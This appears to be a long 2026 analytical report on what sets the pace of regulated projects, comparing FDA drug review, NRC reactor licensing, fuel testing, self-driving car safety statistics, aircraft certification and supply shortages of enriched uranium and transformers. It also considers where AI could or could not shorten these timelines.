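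The calculation assumes that extra time helps reviewers find problems. But no one reviews an application while it waits in a queue, so cutting that wait brings good drugs to patients sooner without letting more bad ones through. AI could do the same if it helped reviewers check the evidence just as well in fewer hours. If staff accepted the AI's mistakes, however, the faster review would be less reliable.

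Asking for less evidence is riskier than reading the same evidence faster, because reviewers can't find a harm that the trials were too small or too short to record. Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, propose that regulators state what uncertainty each major requirement is meant to settle. Laboratory comparisons may settle the uncertainty about a close copy of an existing biological drug, but only a trial can settle it for an Alzheimer's drug with a target that nobody has tested in people.

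The case for faster review is stronger before Phase I than before a drug goes on sale. A mistaken decision to allow a Phase I trial exposes 20 to 100 closely watched volunteers, compared with possibly millions of patients after a mistaken approval. A delay before Phase I also holds up every later step. But healthy volunteers get no medical benefit from the drug, which is a good reason to keep an independent check on their safety even if the regulator reduces its role.

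## What sets the timetable for a new nuclear reactor?

Construction usually takes most of the time between applying to build a reactor and selling its electricity. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build and operate a commercial reactor. Its reviews have become much faster, but the reactors it approved in 2026 are still years from producing power.

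### The steps, and which of them overlap

TerraPower is building Kemmerer 1, a 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming cooled by liquid sodium instead of water. The table combines dates from Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026), TerraPower's schedule and trade reports. Dates after 2026 are planned.

| Step | Dates at Kemmerer 1 | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Unveiled in August 2020 | Most later steps |
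| Talks with the NRC before applying | At least two years, to March 2024 | Design |
| Review of the construction permit | May 2024 to March 2026 (22 months) | Site work |
| Work on non-nuclear buildings | From June 2024 | Permit review |
| Construction of the plant | April 2026 to February 2031 (58 months) | Operating-licence review |
| Operating licence | Application due by March 2028 | Construction |
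| Fuel loading and start-up tests | 2030 to 2031 | End of construction |

The 22-month review followed extensive preparation. TerraPower met with the NRC more than 60 times before it applied, according to Wilson (2026) in *Licensing of the Natrium Reactor and Construction Update*. The NRC also approved 15 of TerraPower's topical reports, each of which settles a technical question in advance. TerraPower's chief executive told Nuclear Engineering International that the company had worked with NRC staff for over four years to get the permit, about twice as long as the formal review.

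TerraPower will need a second permission, an operating licence, before it can load fuel, which it plans to do in 2030. If it applies in March 2028 and the NRC takes 18 months, the licence will arrive in September 2029, leaving a few months of slack. If the review takes 22 months, like the first, nearly all of that slack will be gone.

TerraPower's construction plan for Kemmerer 1 looks optimistic. It allows 36 months from the first nuclear concrete to fuel loading (Yurman, *TerraPower Natrium Reactor on the Grid by 2031*, 2025). China General Nuclear, which builds one design repeatedly, needed about 61 months from first concrete to a sustained chain reaction at San'ao 1, based on the dates in *First unit at San'ao enters commercial operation* (World Nuclear News, 2026). Kemmerer 1 is less than a third of the size of San'ao 1, and TerraPower expects it to need much less concrete and steel,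 but nobody has built a Natrium reactor before.

Commissioning is short when it goes well. Technicians load the fuel, start the chain reaction, connect the generator to the grid and then raise the power in stages, testing as they go. At Zhangzhou 2 in China, fuel loading began on 11 October 2025 and the reactor was connected to the grid 42 days later (World Nuclear News, *Chinese reactor enters commercial operation*). Going from fuel loading to grid connection took 51 days at Taipingling 1, another Chinese reactor, which received its operating licence on the day loading began (World Nuclear News, *Taipingling 1 connected to the grid*, 2026).

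Vogtle 3, in the US state of Georgia, was much slower. Its operator began loading fuel in October 2022. Georgia Power then expected the reactor to enter service in the first quarter of 2023, but it did not do so until 31 July.

Construction times vary far more than commissioning times. The three reactors that joined a grid in 2025 took from 62 months (in China) to 163 months (in India) to build, according to World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). The association links the shorter time to building standard designs in series. San'ao 1 took 64 months from first concrete to commercial operation, and Vogtle 3 took 125 months.

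### Why a new fuel takes years to test

A reactor designer has to show that the fuel will contain its radioactive material for years, including during an accident. Engineers can test an unused fuel sample in days, but the damage that matters comes from radiation. Neutrons knock atoms out of place, and splitting uranium produces gases and metals that swell or corrode the fuel from inside. Researchers therefore have to put samples in a test reactor and wait for this damage to build up.

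The US Department of Energy's Advanced Gas Reactor programme, which began in 2002, shows how long this can take. It tested TRISO fuel, made of uranium grains less than a millimetre across, each sealed in layers of carbon and silicon carbide. The coating gives each particle its own containment, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). X-energy, another American developer, uses TRISO fuel in its Xe-100 reactor.

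In the first test, Idaho National Laboratory irradiated about 300,000 particles from December 2006 to November 2009. The samples then had to cool because freshly irradiated fuel is too radioactive to move easily. Researchers examined them by remote control behind thick shielding and heated some to 1,600–1,800°C to simulate an accident. The final report on the examination appeared in 2015, almost nine years after irradiation began. In 2020, the NRC accepted a report on the fuel's performance that drew on the first two rounds of tests.

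Some of those 18 years were spent learning to make the particles, and some passed between experiments. More staff, equipment and automation could probably shorten the examinations. The irradiation is harder to shorten. A test reactor can expose fuel to more neutrons than a power reactor would, but heating the fuel much more intensely or damaging it much faster may change how it fails.

Computer models can help researchers choose which samples to irradiate and estimate how the fuel behaves at temperatures between those they tested. They can also show that a small change to a known fuel is unlikely to matter. But the models need measurements of irradiated fuel, and they can miss a kind of failure that nobody has seen. When researchers examined fuel from the first test, they found that cracks in an inner carbon layer had let palladium, which forms when uranium splits, attack the silicon carbide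 in a few particles. Once researchers have seen such a process, they can model it, and the next fuel may need fewer tests.

Old data can save even more time. TerraPower's first fuel closely resembles metal fuel that American test reactors burned decades ago, so the company could build on existing data. It still intends to send the NRC an addendum to its plan for qualifying a later version, Type 1A. The company also postponed its original 2028 start because it could not rely on Russia for enriched uranium, according to Reuters Events' *TerraPower’s Natrium on schedule, fuel remains a concern*.

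### Faster reviews in the United States

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, that told the NRC to set binding deadlines. The agency must make a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on an application to keep an existing one running. It may pause a deadline only if the applicant is at fault. The NRC charges companies by the hour for reviews, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees. The order gave the agency until November 2026 to issue the final rules.

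The NRC approved no commercial reactor for construction in 2025 but approved three projects in 2026. The table compares their reviews with that of Vogtle 3 and 4, whose dates come from the NRC's *Issued Combined Licenses and Limited Work Authorizations for Vogtle*. Review times run from the NRC's acceptance of the application, or the formal start of its review, to its decision.

| Project | Planned review | Actual review | From final safety evaluation to decision |
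|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4 (2012) | – | 44 months | 6 months |
| Kemmerer 1 (March 2026) | 27 months | 22 months | 3 months |
| Clinch River (September 2026) | 18 months | 14 months | 3–4 months |
| Long Mott (November 2026) | 18 months | 18 months | 11 days or less |

The NRC finished its safety evaluation for Kemmerer 1 about eight months early, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor*. In July 2025, it had set a tighter target of the end of that year, which it missed by a few months. The Tennessee Valley Authority had held an early site permit for Clinch River, its planned 300-megawatt reactor, since 2019, according to *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026), so the NRC had already examined the site.

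The comparison with Vogtle exaggerates the improvement, because Vogtle's owners received a single licence to build and operate the reactors, while the 2026 permits cover only construction. The order's 18-month limit applies to applications to "construct and operate", and none of the 2026 decisions shows that the NRC can decide on both in that time.

Even so, the last column suggests that the agency has cut much of the waiting. After the safety evaluation, most of the remaining work is a hearing and a vote by the commissioners. At Vogtle this took half a year, partly because the NRC was also finishing its approval of changes to the reactor's standard design. At Long Mott, a Texas plant with four X-energy reactors, it took less than two weeks.

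Part 53, the new licensing rule for advanced reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. All three companies had already applied by then, so the rule did not cause these gains. The older rules assume a water-cooled reactor, so developers of other kinds have to ask for exemptions. Under Part 53, an applicant can instead show that its design meets safety goals, using estimates of how likely each accident is and how much harm it would do.

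Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that the new rule is optional and the older routes remain open. The rule should save time on exemptions, but the risk calculations are a lot of work. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* warns that a company that starts the calculations late could lose the time it saved.

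### The Energy Department's test reactors

The Department of Energy can authorise some test reactors itself, without an NRC licence. In May 2025 Trump set a goal for three new designs to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Four designs met the deadline. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was first, at Idaho National Laboratory, followed by Valar Atomics' Ward 250. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that Deployable Energy's Unity was the third, which met the target. Aalo Atomics followed on 4 July.

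Going from an order to four working chain reactions in about 13 months is very fast by nuclear standards, and it shows that small teams can build a reactor core quickly when they have fuel and a willing regulator. But at least three of the four, those of Antares, Valar and Aalo, were "zero-power" demonstrations, in which the reactor produces almost no heat. Aalo used a separate Critical Test Reactor for its demonstration (Sonal Patel, 2026, *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*). A zero-power test confirms the calculations of how neutrons behave in the core, but it gives little evidence of whether the cooling system works at full power or what condition the fuel will be in after three years.

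These tests could still shorten later reviews. The executive order told the NRC to create a quicker route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department has tested and shown to be safe, and the NRC has proposed a rule that would do so. Its reviewers would look only at the risks that commercial use adds. The time saved will depend on how much the earlier test covered. A zero-power demonstration would leave most questions about heat, materials and accidents unanswered.

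### AI in licensing

A reactor application can run to thousands of pages, much of it describing the same equipment in different formats. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced that they were working on AI tools to draft the engineering and safety reports needed for permits and licences. Atomic Canyon, a start-up, built an AI search tool for the NRC's public archive, and the operator of California's Diablo Canyon plant adopted the tool. The NRC's 2023 AI strategy covers AI for its staff and AI in the plants it regulates.

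X-energy and TerraPower did not mention AI when they explained why their permits came early. X-energy's chief executive credited the NRC's efficiency and reforms required by Congress, and TerraPower credited its early talks with the agency. AI may still have helped, but faster drafting can't explain why the NRC issued the Long Mott permit less than two weeks after completing its safety evaluation.

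Saving time on a document does not always bring the reactor into service sooner. If AI let TerraPower finish its operating-licence application six months early, the company would still have to wait until 2030 to load fuel, because it would not have finished building the reactor. Saving six months before the first application could have mattered more, provided the design was ready and the staff were waiting only for the paperwork.

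*Fission for Algorithms* (2025), by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, criticizes the use of AI in licensing. Its central objection is that licensing is more than paperwork, because engineers find weaknesses in a design while they work out how to justify it. They may miss those weaknesses if a language model produces a plausible justification instead. A small mistake in a long technical document can also be hard to spot.

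Developers reply that their tools gather and arrange analysis that engineers have already done, and that people check and correct the drafts. This is a good answer for routine sections, because an engineer learns very little from copying a pump's specifications into a second format. It is weaker for the parts of an application that argue why an accident can't happen, and the distinction between arranging analysis and doing it will become harder to maintain as AI becomes able to do more of the analysis. Developers could test these checks by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the checkers catch.

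### Halve the review, or build a fifth faster?

Vogtle 3's full timetable is known, so it is useful for comparing the time taken by licensing and construction. The NRC accepted the application on 30 May 2008 and approved the licence on 9 February 2012. Construction began on 2 March 2013, and the reactor entered commercial operation on 31 July 2023, according to World Nuclear Association's *VOGTLE 3*.

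Halving the 44-month review would have saved 22 months. If every later step had happened earlier by the same amount, the reactor would have entered service at the end of September 2021. Cutting the 125 months of construction by a fifth would have saved more, 25 months, and brought the date to the end of June 2021.

Cutting construction time by a fifth saves more than halving the review whenever construction takes more than two and a half times as long as the review. The next table applies this comparison to the other durations. Its last two rows combine Clinch River's review with the construction times of other reactors, because Clinch River has no construction time of its own yet.

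| Review and construction times | Saved by halving the review | Saved by building a fifth faster |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3: 44 and 125 months | 22 months | 25 months |
| Kemmerer 1, as planned: 22 and 58 months | 11 months | 12 months |
| Clinch River's review, San'ao 1's construction: 14 and 64 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| Clinch River's review, Vogtle 3's construction: 14 and 125 months | 7 months | 25 months |

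Faster reviews have made construction the better place to save time. When a review takes 18 months, cutting construction time by a fifth saves more than halving the review if construction takes longer than 45 months. All three reactors that joined a grid in 2025 took longer than that to build. Even an instant review would have made the Vogtle 3 project only 1.3 times faster, counting from the day the NRC accepted the application.

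Vogtle's construction delays lasted longer than its entire licensing review. When the project won approval in 2012, its owners expected the reactor to enter service in 2016, according to NucNet, but it entered service about seven years late. One cause was that builders started before engineers had finished the detailed design and then had to redo work. AI might save more time by completing and checking the design before construction starts than by drafting the licence application.

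A permit can also arrive before the customer is ready to use it. Dow, the chemical company behind Long Mott, has not decided whether to build the plant. It expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and, if it goes ahead, to start the reactors in the early 2030s. Dow wants the design, equipment and materials in place before it commits most of the money, which should reduce the risk of repeating Vogtle's delays. Even if the NRC had issued the permit nine months sooner, Dow would still have had to do that work.

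## How much testing do self-driving cars and new aircraft need?

Developers of self-driving cars and new aircraft have to show that fatal accidents will be very rare, and the rarer an event is, the longer it takes to measure how often it happens. Robotaxi companies have gathered most of their evidence while already carrying passengers. Aircraft makers can't do that, so they rely heavily on analyzing the design.

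### Counting miles

The rule of three also works for driving, with miles in place of patients. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its own death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive that far without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, and worked out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance.

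Even a perfect driver would need that many miles to prove its safety, and any death raises the total. The fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim with one death, and about 580 million with two.

Showing that the cars are better than people can take far longer than showing that they are no worse. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results at 95% confidence. The last row is for cars that are actually 20% better, and gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of showing that they are better by any amount.

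| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show the cars are no worse, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show the cars are better, if they are 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so comparing injury rates takes about a seventieth of the miles. The size of the improvement matters too, as it does in drug trials. If self-driving cars caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, a fleet would have a better than 85% chance of having no more than two deaths in 580 million miles. That would be few enough to show that the fleet was safer than human drivers, in a small fraction of 11 billion miles.

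### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) had put the total at just over 220 million, so the fleet must have passed 275 million in early July.

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths. Its cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but a fair comparison includes such crashes because the figures for human drivers include them. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi because it covers freeways and country roads. If Waymo's cars do cause 80% fewer deaths, the company would reach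 the 580 million miles needed to show it around the end of 2027 at the pace of spring 2026, and sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The company's figures imply about three of these, where human drivers would have had about 58. With only three cases, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, but it can't be due to chance alone.

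Waymo takes its own crash figures from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. The human figures come from police records for the same areas, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where the robotaxis drive most. People don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

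Researchers outside the company have found similar results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. The researchers reviewed reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars from 2021 to 2024, and judged that people would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that people would have reported, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. It also had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but its cars had driven few miles there.

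The study did not cover freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper adds that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%. This suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference.

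Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. Insurance claims help to account for the old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

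Waymo's improvement over human drivers also depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, so these make up nearly half of its injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, so it can cover every company that reports to NHTSA but can't show how often any company's cars crash. Its results for intersections are consistent with Waymo's.

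Waymo's record is therefore good evidence for Waymo's cars in the cities where they drive. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only roads the company has already mapped, and none of the cities in the data gets much snow. The record is not evidence about other companies' cars. IIHS could not calculate those companies' crash rates because, unlike Waymo, they don't publish their driverless mileage.

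### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that every car in the fleet drives the same way and that this never changes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Derek Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, who points out that the RAND argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". But Waymo keeps releasing new software and pools the miles from every release.

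If each new version had to start from zero, Waymo would need about 16 months at its spring 2026 pace to drive another 275 million miles. A company that makes a major change every few months would never finish. A large mistake would show up in injuries much sooner. The fleet drives about 17 million miles a month and has about 11 injury crashes, so a version that doubled the rate would have about 23 in its first month, which would be hard to miss. A version that raised the rate by a tenth would add about one crash a month, and the increase would take more than four years to detect reliably.

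Restarting the count of test miles from zero is too strict when little has changed. A new version usually shares most of its software with the old one, and a change to how the car parks has little bearing on how it behaves at 40 miles per hour. But replacing the whole driving model or the sensors could introduce faults that the old version never had. The number of miles driven doesn't show how much of the old record still applies, so engineers have to judge that from what they changed. Similarly, when a fleet moves to a new city, insurers have to decide how much weight to give its record elsewhere.

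Waymo checks each release before it goes on the road, using a written argument called a safety case. The company lists the ways the car could cause harm, sets a standard for each, and collects tests and analysis to show that the new version meets them. Afterwards, it uses crash statistics to find out whether these checks worked. That order seems right, since relying on crash statistics to find faults would mean waiting for people to be injured.

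### Permission to drive

Proof of a self-driving car's death rate requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving, which only a commercial fleet can easily do. A regulator that demanded this proof before launch would probably never get it.

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles. The federal regulator, NHTSA, sets safety standards, and the manufacturer declares that its car meets them. NHTSA doesn't approve driving software before release, though it can investigate crashes and order recalls. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals and meet the ordinary standards. A company that leaves out these controls may need an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. General Motors applied for one in 2022 for the Origin, a robotaxi with no steering wheel, and dropped the vehicle in 2024 without having received a decision. NHTSA has since become more willing to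 accommodate such vehicles. In August 2025 it gave Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, an exemption for demonstration rides, and the next month it announced plans to rewrite standards that assume a human driver.

**State permits.** States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public use, and companies need a second agency's permission to charge passengers. Waymo received its permit for driverless testing in October 2018 and permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, nearly five years later. The permits account for only part of that gap, because Waymo was still developing its cars for much of it. Arizona requires little more than a written statement that the car meets the law. Texas had similarly light rules until it passed a law in 2025 that requires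 commercial driverless operators to get state authorisation.

The European Union and China both require type approval, which means a public authority must approve a model before the maker can sell it. In the EU, approval in one member state is valid in all of them. EU rules from 2022 allow approval of fully driverless vehicles, but only for up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, and national governments decide where they may operate. In December 2025, China approved its first two models that can drive themselves in limited conditions while a person stays ready to take over. Chinese robotaxis run under separate permits from city governments, which usually let a company move in stages from testing to paid service.

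Type approval can delay a software update as well as a launch, because the maker may have to get the approval extended if the update affects functions the authority approved. An American company can release the same update as soon as it is satisfied with it, but may have to recall it later.

### Why aircraft makers argue from the design

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate, which a regulator issues after finding that the design meets its safety rules. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The maker also needs approval to manufacture the aircraft, and anyone who carries paying passengers needs an operating certificate.

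Under FAA guidance for airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The European regulator applies the same figure to electric air taxis that carry paying passengers. By the rule of three, showing this through flight testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than 800 years to fly that many hours.

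Engineers therefore break the problem into parts they can test. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers and can land safely with either one. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in ten billion, a tenth of the maximum allowed. A company could check the failure rate of a single computer with 300,000 failure-free hours of testing, which would take 100 computers in a laboratory about four months.

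The multiplication works only if the two computers fail independently. If one failure in every 1,000 had a cause that also disabled the other computer, such as a faulty shared power supply, the aircraft would lose both about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Engineers spend much of the analysis looking for such shared causes, and regulators can certify an aircraft despite an error in that analysis, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

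Software needs a different argument because it doesn't wear out, and two computers running the same faulty program will make the same mistake at the same time. Developers of critical aircraft software usually follow a standard called DO-178C, which requires them to link every requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. These links expose untested requirements and code that serves no requirement. The method suits conventional programs better than neural networks, because engineers can't identify which part of a network fulfils a particular requirement.

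Flight tests check whether the analysis describes the real aircraft. Pilots measure how it handles, how far it can fly and what happens after they shut down a motor. For a test to count towards certification, inspectors must first confirm that the aircraft matches the approved drawings. The company may have flown prototypes for years without any of those flights counting.

### Joby's air taxi

The Californian company Joby Aviation is developing an electric air taxi that takes off vertically and then flies on its wings. Joby divides certification into five stages. In the first three, the company and the FAA agree on the rules that apply, acceptable ways to show compliance, and detailed plans, in that order. In the fourth, Joby tests and analyses the parts and systems, and the FAA reviews the results. The last stage includes flights by FAA pilots, which can begin once the agency issues a Type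 Inspection Authorization.

Joby completed the first stage in 2020, but two years later the FAA decided to certify such aircraft as a special class instead of as small aeroplanes. It published the final criteria for Joby's aircraft in March 2024. The table compares dates that Joby or reporters gave with what had happened by November 2026.

| Date given | Expected event | Position in November 2026 |
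|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Passenger service in 2024 | US service expected in 2027 |
| November 2025 | Test flights by FAA pilots in early 2026 | Not begun; the pilots' training expected in the first half of 2027 |
| Mid-2026 | Commercial flights by the end of 2026 | Expected in 2027 |

24/7 Wall St. (2025) reported in November 2025 that Joby had completed about 70% of its share of stage four and the FAA more than 50% of its own. That month, Joby switched on the first aircraft built for the FAA's test flights. According to Joby Aviation's *Joby Begins Power-On Testing of First Conforming Aircraft* (2025), the aircraft still had to undergo thousands of hardware and software tests before FAA pilots could fly it.

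The review of the evidence then sped up. The FAA's share of stage four rose by a record 18 percentage points in one quarter, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Reports Fourth Quarter 2025 Financial Results* (2026). Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End* reported that in mid-2026 the company still considered itself on schedule and had "a finite amount of work" left before the flights that count.

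By November 2026 the schedule had slipped again. Joby now expects to train the FAA's pilots and do more of its own flight testing in the first half of 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*). The FAA's test flights were a few months away in November 2025 and were no closer a year later. A federal pilot programme may let Joby carry passengers before it has a type certificate, but the company's policy chief said this would depend on "substantial" flight testing with the FAA. Joby has given no date for the certificate.

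Joby's American rival Archer has also moved its first passenger flights to 2027. AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) links each company's date to a different flight-test milestone that it has yet to reach. Archer must still make a piloted flight that switches from hovering to flying on the wings.

### What AI can shorten

AI can do much of the desk work in testing cars and aircraft, but each task leads to a physical step or a decision a person has to make.

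| Task | What AI can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Search code and designs for errors and shared causes of failure | Fix the fault and repeat the tests it affects |
| Generating test cases | Propose rare combinations of traffic, weather and broken parts | Run the important ones on a real vehicle or test rig |
| Tracing requirements | Link requirements to code and tests, and flag gaps | Engineers and the regulator must accept the links |
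| Reading crash reports | Sort reports by severity and type | Companies must report their crashes and mileage |
| Flight testing | Plan flights and analyse the measurements | Build the aircraft, inspect it and fly it |

AI could speed up the reading of crash reports. The IIHS researchers did this by hand, and according to The Philadelphia Inquirer they warned that it won't be sustainable as fleets grow. An AI could sort thousands of reports in a day, and researchers could check a sample. It couldn't calculate a crash rate for a company that keeps its mileage secret, but a change in federal reporting rules would fix that.

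For aircraft, the time AI saves depends on how early it finds a fault. Suppose an AI notices that two flight computers share a vulnerable power supply. If the aircraft hasn't been built yet, correcting the design may take days. If the company has already built the aircraft for the FAA's tests, it may have to replace the wiring, have inspectors check it again and repeat test flights. AI could therefore save months of flight testing by preventing repeats, even though it can't make a test flight shorter. It would save less time for a company in Joby's position, where the aircraft is built but the FAA's pilots still have to train.

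## When do materials, parts and skilled workers set the pace?

A shortage delays a project if a part or material arrives after everything else is ready. Faster design makes this more likely, because finishing the drawings early does not shorten a factory's delivery time. Regulated industries are especially exposed because they often can't buy from whichever supplier has stock.

### Why regulated supply is slow to adjust

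The maker of a regulated product usually has to qualify a new supplier before using it, which means showing that the supplier's parts or materials meet the required standard every time. Changing a factory, material or process can require new tests and sometimes a regulator's approval.

When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves how and where the company makes it. If the company makes a major change, such as moving a complex process to another factory, it typically has to produce several full-size batches there and show that they match the old ones. It then applies to the FDA, which aims to decide within four months. So another company's idle factory is little help in a sudden shortage.

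Suppliers of safety-critical reactor parts need an audited quality programme, with records that trace each piece of metal to its source. Without one, the buyer must test an ordinary part and document why it is good enough. Even an established supplier may need permission to make something new. Framatome needed the NRC's approval to make TRISO fuel at its existing nuclear fuel plant in Richland, Washington, according to World Nuclear News' *TRISO approval, HALEU pact advance US nuclear fuel* (2026).

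Statistical requirements determine much of the testing of aircraft materials. Where the failure of one part would cause the structure to fail, FAA rules require engineers to use a strength that 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. Where other parts could take over the load, 90% is enough. If an engineer tests a new carbon-fibre composite and uses the strength of the weakest sample, the 90% standard takes 29 samples, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. That is enough to be 95% sure that at least one comes from the weakest 10% of the material. The 99% standard takes 299. Engineers can use fewer samples if they know how the strengths are distributed, but they need separate tests for different loads and for hot, damp conditions. Soaking the samples can take weeks.

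Skipping these checks is risky. Utility Dive warns that turbine makers that bring in new suppliers too quickly risk poor quality and shorter-lived components.

### Five inputs in short supply

| Input | Wait or capacity | Main limits on expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel for advanced reactors | About 21 tonnes from the US government by the end of 2028; new commercial capacity from 2029 | Uncertain demand, then factory building and licences |
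| Large transformers | 128 weeks on average (August 2026) | Special steel, custom designs |
| Large gas turbines | Five years or more (July 2026) | Blade casting, skilled labour |
| Cell therapies | Six months for one cancer treatment (2022) | Trained staff, approved facilities, uncertain demand |
| Laboratory monkeys | About two and a half to four and a half years from mating to study | Breeding speed, export bans, uncertain demand |

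Most advanced reactor designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains 5% to 20% uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, compared with up to 5% in ordinary reactor fuel. American suppliers did not yet sell HALEU commercially in July 2026, when the Department of Energy allocated more of its own small supply, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026).

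The Department of Energy projected in the Federal Register (2025) that more than 40 tonnes of enriched uranium would be needed by 2030. It expects to have 21.2 tonnes available by the end of 2028 and a total of 23.4 tonnes by the end of 2030, according to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. Nearly all of this supply comes from diluting highly enriched uranium. The American company Centrus also runs 16 demonstration centrifuges, but they produce about 900 kilograms a year and would need more than 40 years to make 40 tonnes.

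GAO describes a "chicken and egg" problem in which enrichment companies hesitate to build without firm orders, while reactor developers struggle to attract investment without a reliable source of fuel. The enrichment companies have reason to be cautious. A 2021 industry survey predicted that developers would need 125 tonnes by 2025, but by then nobody had deployed an advanced commercial reactor in the United States.

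Government funding and orders from reactor developers have started to break the deadlock. In January 2026 the department awarded $900 million each to Centrus and General Matter to build HALEU capacity. The reactor developer Antares is paying Centrus in advance, according to World Nuclear News' *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract* (2026). Centrus has also agreed to supply fuel for up to five Oklo reactors from 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment* (2026).

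In December 2026 Centrus brought forward its target for 96 new groups of centrifuges by 13 years, to 2033. It credited larger factories, faster purchasing and construction, and customer commitments, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus accelerates enrichment expansion plans* (2026). This suggests a large part of the earlier delay was commercial. But 2033 is only a target, and Centrus doesn't expect to submit its final licence amendments to the NRC until the third quarter of 2027.

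Power stations of every kind, including nuclear reactors, need transformers to connect to the grid. Transformers and gas turbines don't need pre-market approval the way drugs do, but buyers still face long waits for them, which shows how slowly heavy industry expands even without that requirement.

Transformer lead times have risen over four years from about six months to more than two years, according to a Johns Hopkins University study described in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026). *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives average lead times of 128 weeks for large transformers and 144 weeks for the largest, which connect power plants to the grid. *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) cites a PwC estimate that the longest waits for high-capacity models reach four years.

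Manufacturers usually build large transformers to order, so one often can't replace another. The cores need a special steel that only one American mill makes. Johns Hopkins researchers expect the United States to be almost 15% short of transformers by 2030 if demand stays high. With modest growth in demand, there would be enough. AI is making the problem worse. Trapnell (2026) reports in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* that data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the expected shortage of grid equipment.

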